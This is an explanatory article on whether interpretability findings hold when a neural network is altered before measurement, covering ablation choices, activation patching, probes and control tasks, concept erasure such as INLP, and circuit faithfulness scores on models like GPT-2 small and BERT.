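# Are interpretability findings valid when a neural network is altered before it is measured?

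## What does it mean to alter a network before measuring it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network turns an input into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and converts the result into an answer. The constants in this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples. Nobody chooses them by hand, so nobody knows in advance what any of them does.

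Many interpretability experiments begin by changing the network. A researcher may switch a part off, overwrite an internal value, edit the weights or train the network further, and then measure what it does. The measurement describes the altered network, but the researcher usually wants to know about the original. A finding carries over if it is also true of the original network. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

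### How a transformer completes a sentence

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", an English speaker expects "John".

The transformer first splits the sentence into tokens, here roughly one per word, and looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum, with every layer reading from it and adding its output to it.

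Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. At the final "to", a head gives every position up to that point a share of its attention, with the shares summing to one, and adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted by their shares. If most of its attention goes to "John", it can bring that name to the end of the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each number in the result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. An activation is any value or vector the network computes along the way. Unlike the weights, activations differ from one sentence to the next.

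After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The final position matters most because it is the only one with access to the whole sentence. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

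Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are sums too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the score of a token as the total of what each component adds to it. Leaving a normalisation step aside:

logit(John) = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) · u(John)

where u(John) is the column of the final matrix that belongs to "John". This is why researchers can speak of what a single head contributes to an answer, and why removing one head looks like a natural experiment.

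### The task with two names

The sentence about the apple belongs to a task called indirect object identification, the most heavily studied test case in this literature. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two names and repeats one as the giver, and the network has to supply the other, the recipient. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

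The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network gives "John" a logit of 16.0 and "Mary" 13.0. The logit difference is 3.0, and softmax makes "John" e^3.0, or about 20, times as probable as "Mary". A researcher then ablates one head, and the scores become 14.2 and 13.4. The difference drops to 0.8, and "John" is only about 2.2 times as probable. The right name still has the higher score, so a count of right and wrong answers would not change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) makes the more general point that accuracy loses information when a network fails nearly always or succeeds nearly always. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' scores equally, which suits a task about choosing between them.

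Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 on 100,000 real examples, with the recipient scoring above the giver 99.3% of the time. The recipient's mean probability was only 49%, since other words also receive some. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same network. This may be because a right answer presumably has to outscore the whole vocabulary and not just the other name. Papers also differ in the order of subtraction. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, subtracts the giver's score from the recipient's, as Wang and colleagues do. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) subtracts in the opposite order, so success is a negative number.

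### Four ways to alter a network

The lightest alteration lasts for a single run and leaves the weights unchanged. While the network processes a sentence, the researcher replaces an activation with another value, and the later layers compute from that value. Ablation uses a value that carries no information about the input, such as zeros or the component's average over many sentences. Activation patching uses the activation from another input, such as the output of the same head on a sentence in which John is the giver. Steering adds a chosen vector to the existing activation to push behaviour in one direction, such as towards refusing a request. Ferrando and colleagues write f(x | do(c = h)) for the output on input x when the researcher sets component c to the value h. The effect of the intervention is the difference between that output and the ordinary output, f(x).

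An edit to the weights applies to every input until someone undoes it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes activation patching, which acts within one pass through the network, from weight-space ablation, which produces an edited network and tests that. The two can have the same effect, as when setting a head's output weights to zero matches replacing its output with zeros on every run. Other weight edits aim to change a specific fact, such as the city that a language model gives as the location of a landmark.

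Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network. It also changes weights, but the training procedure determines the changes and may spread them over many weights. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests, and then looks inside it for signs of refusal, knows the purpose of the training but still has to find out how it changed the activations.

The most thorough alteration is to retrain the network so that it is easier to measure. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes something close to this, a language model trained so that most of its weights are zero. Having fewer connections to trace makes it easier to find a circuit, a subset of components that carries out a task. But this is a new network, so any resemblance to an ordinary one needs separate evidence.

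Training a probe does not alter the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts some property, such as which of the two names came first. The network stays frozen and computes the same activations it would compute without the probe. Any information the probe finds is therefore present in the original network, though the network may not use it.

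### What a finding can be about

Suppose a researcher ablates part of GPT-2 small and then sees an attention head copying "John" to the end of the sentence. The researcher could report this as a fact about the altered network, the original network, or language models of this kind, and the same claim could be true of one but false of another.

Wang and colleagues ran into an example by accident. They had found three heads, which they called name mover heads, that attend to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. To check that they had missed none, they ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now supplying the name, and the team labelled the eight with the largest direct effect backup name mover heads. One of these eight behaves quite differently in the original network, where it attends mostly to the giver's name and copies that. "This head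 promotes the recipient" is thus true of the altered network and false of the original. (The contrast is not always so sharp. Four of the eight already resembled name movers before the ablation.)

We can still make a weaker claim about the original network, that it contains heads that would supply the recipient's name if someone ablated the name movers. This is a fact about the original network because its weights determine what happens under the ablation. But it describes what the network would do in a condition that ordinary text may never produce, and people can easily misreport it as something the network actually does.

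Whether a finding holds for other networks of the same kind is a separate question, which arises even when nobody has altered the network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of language models. He examined nine versions at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Versions of the same size differed only in their random starting point. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens of text, in small and large models alike, but their location varied much more. It therefore seems safer to generalise about when such heads appear in training than about which layer they sit in. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, a small set of heads again had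 a direct effect on the answer. Not all of these heads attended to the two names, however, so a finding can be correct for GPT-2 small and still not hold for GPT-2 medium.

### The dispute over altered networks

On one view, an altered network is a different system, and its behaviour is evidence only about that system. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give this view much of its support in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They point out that an intervention is informative only if it puts the network into a realistic state, and that researchers often assume this without testing it. They tested it for three popular methods, and in each case the altered activations departed from the natural distribution, which is the distribution of activations the network produces on ordinary inputs.

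Patching can produce activations that never occur naturally, partly because of geometry. If the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around zero, patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though both coordinates came from natural activations. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough patches of this sort, the same thing happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. The backup heads are another reason for doubt. As *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* puts it, an importance score taken after an ablation describes a network that has already repaired some of the damage. Neuroscientists have long had a similar worry about injured brains.

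Defenders of intervention answer that nothing else can test causes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as their example. Suppose the activations in some layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request. Those activations may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may cause both while the layer in question has no influence. Observation alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but overwriting the activations and counting refusals can. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Grant and colleagues do not reject this argument, and call causal intervention perhaps the most powerful approach available.

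*Weight-sparse transformers* replies directly to the complaint about unnatural activations. It tests a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the network still performs the task. The paper argues that unnatural activations should harm performance far more often than they help it, so a circuit that passes this test is unlikely to do so because of them. This seems right for tests of that form. But the same assumption weakens the more common experiment, in which a researcher ablates one component and treats a drop in performance as evidence that the component contributes to the task. If unnatural activations tend to do harm by themselves, some of the drop may come from them rather than from the loss of the component's contribution.

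That asymmetry supports a third view, that validity depends on the claim being made. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W. If an intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's output does not change, however unnatural h + v may be. The intervention does not undermine claims about the layer's output, but it can mislead someone making claims about individual weights in W, because it changes the separate products of weights and inputs even though their sums stay the same.

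If validity depends on the claim, researchers need to make claims that match their experiments, and often they do not. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable results. Typically, an experiment shows that changing some components shifts the output, and the paper reports that it has found "the" circuit. Even a modest claim needs the right comparison. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* accepts a causal reading of a single-head ablation only if the effect is larger than that of ablating matched control heads, measured on data not used to choose the head. A claim that the network needs some property also requires an ablation that removes that property, and Jiang (2026) found in *Refit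 the Probe* that deleting a single direction did not remove it.

The third view is the most defensible because it keeps what is right in the other two. Altering a network creates a new system, but comparing that system with the original can still reveal causes in the original. The view does not yet provide a usable procedure, though. Grant and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to decide, for an arbitrary claim, which departures from the natural distribution are harmful.

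## What can be learned from a network left unaltered?

A probe does not alter the network, so its result applies to the original. Interpreting the result is harder, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with how the network produces its answers.

### Training and scoring a probe

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech can train a linear probe. The researcher runs the model on sentences whose words linguists have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, and saves the activation vector h that one layer produces at each word. The probe multiplies h by a matrix A and adds a vector b to get one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels get high probability. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly in sentences not used in training.

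In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers instead of a transformer. They used nearly 40,000 training sentences and 45 labels, and the probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly.

That layer holds information about part of speech, but ELMo may not use it. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a similar problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful classifier might identify objects from the retina's signals, but this would not mean that the retina recognises objects. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, later layers cannot add information about the input. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore decode from an earlier layer anything that a probe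 decodes from a later one. The paper also cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who inserted a property at random into half of their inputs. Probes could decode the property even though it was irrelevant to the task.

### Did the probe learn the answers itself?

A probe with enough weights can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always get label 17. ELMo, the network being probed, cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word from its activation and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

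The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on real parts of speech. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, the larger probe scored higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

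Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but more selective on the second, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to part of speech. If so, the small accuracy lead does not mean that the first layer represents part of speech better.

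Not everyone accepts random labels as the right comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same label every time, which rewards memorisation and bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's measure ranked it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper ranked it the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which penalises a probe that memorises because a more complex probe takes more information to transmit.

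Researchers still use control tasks, and the better controls test for a specific shortcut that the researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

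The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. This is reasonable, but high selectivity does not show that the layer learned to encode the property. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but random weights in the layers above them. The linear probe scored 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6.

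### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of BERT, a 2018 transformer built to predict missing words, with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, presumably because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, and some words indicate sentiment. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

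The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random copies of itself instead of with guessing. The researcher makes B copies with random weights, trains the same kind of probe on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random weights rarely do as well. Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer therefore had to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

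With 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained word vectors, but the final layers of the trained model still did significantly better.

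BERT's layers may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. Twenty random copies make a weak test, and BERT's advantage over them grew in the later layers. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers also calls for a correction for multiple comparisons, as the dead salmon study showed. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by 12, and reaching that threshold would take at least 239 random copies. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". A network that clears it has gained something from training, but may not use what the probe found.

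### Erasing a property to see whether the network uses it

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to alter the network, for example by erasing the property from the activations and checking whether behaviour changes.

For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, a linear probe has a single weight vector w and scores an activation x by the product w·x. The matrix

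P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²

where I is the identity matrix, removes the part of x that lies along w. Take w = (3, 4), so that ‖w‖² = 25. P then has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The activation x = (2, 1) has a score of 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Multiplying by P gives Px = (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 3·0.8 − 4·0.6 = 0. The activation (5, 5), which scores 35, ends up at (0.8, −0.6) as well, because it differs from (2, 1) only along w. After the projection, every activation scores zero and the probe has nothing to go on. (Zero is itself a choice, and ablation raises the same problem.)

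A second probe can often recover the property from the projected activations, because several directions may each predict part of it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step in *Null It Out*, using a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a new probe on the projected activations, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. A second round would leave nothing in the two-dimensional example, but real activations have hundreds of dimensions. They tested INLP on word vectors with male and female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. INLP aims to remove only the information that a linear classifier can use, and a small non-linear network still reached 85.0% accuracy.

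In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what information BERT needs to predict words. They erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from its final activations, passed the result to the layer that chooses a word, and counted correct predictions. They left the word to be predicted in the input, so BERT's original accuracy was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had.

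| Property erased | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
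| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The last two rows best show why information a network encodes should be distinguished from information it uses. Probes find phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information made word prediction very slightly better. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT no longer uses the information by its final layer.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not predict the effect of erasure. The paper prints the rank correlation as 8.5, but correlations run from −1 to 1, so the intended value is evidently 0.085 (p = 0.871). This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are only six properties, and the damage rose with each increase in the number of directions removed, from 22 to 738. Erasing grammatical dependency removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions did almost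 as much harm. If we subtract the loss from random removal, the paper's table gives a correlation of about 0.58 between probe accuracy and the remaining effect, which is also not significant with six points. Elazar and colleagues avoid ranking the properties by importance, for much the same reason.

Other results suggest that the erasure removed the information it was meant to remove. In a second version of the experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words from context. Erasing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a", as one would expect from a network that can no longer tell function words from other words. In the first version, the team also gave the network back the correct labels and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to roughly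 its old level or above for every property except grammatical dependency, where it reached only 73.78%.

### Too much and too little

Erasure can leave some of the property behind. A network that uses the property may then behave as before, leading the researcher to conclude wrongly that the property is unimportant. The non-linear network that scored 85.0% shows how much can remain. Later layers can also make an erased property readable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. More recently, Jiang found that deleting one direction failed to remove a property.

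Erasure that removes too much leads to the opposite mistake. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the excess removal to the probe. If a classifier predicts a person's profession, and gender correlates with profession in the data, a probe for gender will tend to give some weight to profession too. They prove that this can happen even when gender features alone would give the probe perfect accuracy, because the extra weight widens the gap between the two groups of training examples.

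A hypothetical example shows how erasing gender can make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents profession, the second represents gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. Two people in the same profession have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), so the classifier treats them alike. A probe that captured only gender would have w = (0, 1), but because gender and profession are correlated, the learned probe has w = (1, 2). Projecting out w moves the first person to (−0.4, 0.2) and the second to (2, −1). The classifier now assigns them different professions because their gender coordinates differed.

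Kumar and colleagues then tested classifiers trained so that they did not use the property to be erased, which means erasing it should have made no difference. In one test, the task was to spot contradictions between paired sentences, and the erased property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever the property correlated with the task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would count each drop as evidence that the classifier had used the property. Removing random directions as a control does not protect against this error, because random directions have no particular connection to the task. Giving back the property's correct labels is a better safeguard, but it can hide the damage if those labels help with the task.

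Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that the worst of these problems are specific to erasure, not common to all interventions that use a probe. They had BERT choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ... the door", and intervened on its representation of whether the subject was singular or plural. They measured the effect with separate probes, trained on data in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were uncorrelated. Completeness measured how thoroughly the intervention changed the number of the subject ("boy"). Selectivity, defined differently from Hewitt and Liang's, measured how well it preserved the number of the nearby noun ("keys"). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

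In the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but switches the activation to the other value, from singular to plural, instead of removing the distinction. It scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues measure reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 0.46 for INLP and 0.83 for AlterRep. In layers 1 to 9, non-linear methods of switching the value did better than AlterRep, and no method was reliable in every layer.

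One explanation they offer is that a subject is always either singular or plural, so erasing this information may produce activations outside the natural distribution, which the judging probes were not trained on. In that case, INLP's low score partly reflects the probes being unreliable on such activations. The experiment also covers only one model and one grammatical task.

Canby and colleagues respond more convincingly to the charge of removing too little than to the charge of removing too much. AlterRep disturbed the other noun slightly more than INLP did, and a tilted probe will push an activation in the wrong direction whether the aim is to erase a value or to switch it. They also complain that earlier critics asked only whether someone could retrain a network to use the property, not whether the network already used it. This seems unfair to Kumar and colleagues, who kept the classifier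 frozen in their main INLP experiments.

Better erasure methods help with part of the problem. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining relations between words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a non-linear probe to target information that INLP leaves behind. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more powerful intervention may also do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the erased property.

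### What reading alone can settle

Some questions can be answered without altering the system being studied. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of predicting a clinical disorder from brain recordings, where it makes no difference whether the brain uses the pattern that the classifier finds. Measuring an unaltered network can also show how it arranges information. An early probing study by Alain and Bengio found that a linear classifier can separate objects more easily in the deeper layers of image-recognition networks, which is true of the original networks regardless of how they use this information.

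A failed probe is less conclusive, because the network may store the information in a form the probe cannot detect. The word vectors with male and female associations showed that a linear probe can miss information in this way. Elazar and colleagues write that a network cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance, but this is true only if the probe can detect every form in which the network might store the information.

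A probe, however accurate, cannot by itself establish that a network uses the information the probe detects. Two networks could have identical weights up to layer 6 and different weights after it, so that one uses part of speech in its later layers and the other ignores it. Their activations at layer 6 would be the same, so every probe on that layer would score the same on both. Cleanly erasing part of speech at layer 6 would distinguish them, because only the first network's output would change. But it would not show where the first network processes part of speech. Ivanova and colleagues point out that erasing it from an early layer harms performance even if the network doesn't use it until several layers later.

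## Does ablating a component measure what it contributed?

When a researcher ablates a component, the later layers still take an input in its place, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value. The measured effect depends partly on that choice.

### Five replacement values

Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, M(x) for the original network's output, and M_A(x, a) for the network's output when the researcher sets the component to a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the effect of an ablation by its loss gap:

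Δ = E[L(M_A(X, replacement), M(X))]

Here E is the average over the task's inputs, and L is a loss that grows as the altered network's output moves away from the original's. For language models, L is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Common ablations differ only in what they replace the component with.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) |
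|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the component's average over the task's inputs |
| Resample | A(X′), its output on another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), its output on a matched input π(x) |
| Optimal | a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] |

Zero ablating a component in a transformer is the same as deleting it, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and adding zeros changes nothing, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). Mean ablation replaces the component with a constant.

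Counterfactual ablation is activation patching used as an ablation. The matched input keeps most of x and changes the part that matters for the task. For the sentence about Mary and the apple, Li and Janson use the same wording with other random names. Several papers call this resample ablation too, which makes their results easy to confuse. The optimal constant a* has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, making repeated small changes to reduce the loss.

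Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total ablations, meaning that they replace a component's output with a value that is statistically independent of the input x. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the counterfactual input π(x) shares most of its words with x, so the component's output on π(x) may still carry useful information about x.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can increase the loss. Deletion removes information that the later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement may make the network process x as if it were a different input, or it may conflict with the outputs of the remaining components, so that the later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

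They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The original network outputs probabilities (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. If the component's information were removed, a well-calibrated network would output (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the original output. If a researcher inserts the component's value for the second input while the network processes the first, the output is (0, 1). This gives the right answer zero probability, so the divergence is infinite.

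Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found a similar effect in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Pythia-2.8b had to name a famous player's sport, and only three sports counted in the scoring, so guessing would get 33%. Mean ablation of the whole network lowered accuracy to about that level. Patching in activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport lowered it to 0%. The patch had supplied the other player's sport, so the network did much worse than it would have with no information.

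Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, and argue that the best replacement for this purpose is the one that does least damage. Their proof that optimal ablation has the smallest gap of any total ablation is short. Let

g(a) = E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

be the average loss when the researcher always uses the value a. A total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution that does not depend on the input. Its gap is therefore the average of g over the values it draws. Zero and mean ablation always draw the same value, while resampling draws many. Since a* minimises g, no value of g is below g(a*), and no average of such values can be below it either. So Δ_opt ≤ Δ.

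The proof relies on the replacement value being independent of the input. If the value can vary with the input, the researcher might happen to insert a helpful one each time, and the loss could fall below g(a*). The inequality therefore does not cover counterfactual ablation.

It also follows that when another total ablation has a larger gap than optimal ablation, the excess cannot be due to missing information, because the optimal constant contains no information about the input either. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. They use the word broadly, as a few invented networks show.

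### Three small networks

The table gives the average squared change in a network's output when a researcher ablates a component with value a. In the first network, the output is a itself, which has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. In the other two, a is +1 or −1 with equal chance.

| Ablation | Output a | Output a² | Output ab, where b always equals a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
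| Resample | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first network, mean ablation raises the expected squared error by the variance of a. Zero ablation raises it by the variance plus the square of the mean, 1 + 3² = 10, and resampling raises it by twice the variance because the original and the replacement both vary. The mean is the optimal constant here. Li and Janson note that this holds for squared error whenever the output is linear in the component and the coefficient is independent of the component's value.

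The second network always outputs 1. Setting a to zero, which is also its mean, changes the output to 0 and raises the loss by 1. Resampling a does not change the output, because (+1)² and (−1)² are equal, so either +1 or −1 is an optimal constant. The output depends on a being present but not on its sign. Zero ablation detects this dependence, but optimal ablation does not. Calling the difference "spoofing" hides the fact that the component supplied something the network needed, even though it supplied the same thing every time.

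In the third network, the output is also always 1. Setting a to zero makes the product 0, which gives a squared error of 1. A resampled a agrees with b half the time, for an error of 0, and disagrees half the time, for an error of (−1 − 1)² = 4, so the average error is 2. If a is replaced with a constant c, the error (cb − 1)² averages c² + 1 because b averages zero. The best constant is therefore 0, and even optimal ablation gives an error of 1.

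But ablating *a* destroys no information, because *b* contains all of it. Performance drops because the remaining network still multiplies two numbers, and one of them is now wrong. A network retrained without *a* could output 1 every time and perform just as well. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely, since there may be no neutral value to insert. The optimal gap is best understood as an upper limit on how much the missing information reduces performance.

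### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time, on the task with two names. They also included counterfactual mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over the sentences with substituted names. For each method, they divided the optimal gap by that method's gap, then ranked the components and measured how closely the ranking matched the one from counterfactual ablation.

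| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, about two-thirds of the mean-ablation gap and almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation gap would disappear with a better constant replacement value. The correlation of 0.590 suggests that zero ablation also changes the order of the components, so its ranking may be unreliable too.

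The right-hand column is weaker evidence that optimal ablation is the best of these methods, because nobody knows the components' true contributions. Li and Janson instead use counterfactual ablation as the reference, since a matched sentence conflicts less with what the other components supply. The two methods also agree less about the size of the gaps than the 88.9% suggests. Averaged over all components, the gap is 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation, more than eight times as large. Some components must have counterfactual gaps far above their optimal ones, and these are likely to be among those that interest researchers most.

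### One circuit, many scores

The choice matters even more when researchers test a whole circuit, because they ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the two-name task this way, using mean ablation, and found that it kept 87% of the original network's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the procedure.

One change was to ablate edges, the connections through which one component receives another's output, instead of whole components. Ablating a component changes the input to every later component that receives its output, whereas ablating an edge changes the input to only one of them. Ablating edges raised the scores substantially, and the median was well over 100% when the test also followed the word positions specified in the circuit. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test best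 matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Using activations from a matched prompt instead of the mean also lowered them, although the difference was not significant for edges. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's result by the network's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores with the second. Scores on individual prompts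 also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can average near 100% and still behave unlike the network on many prompts.

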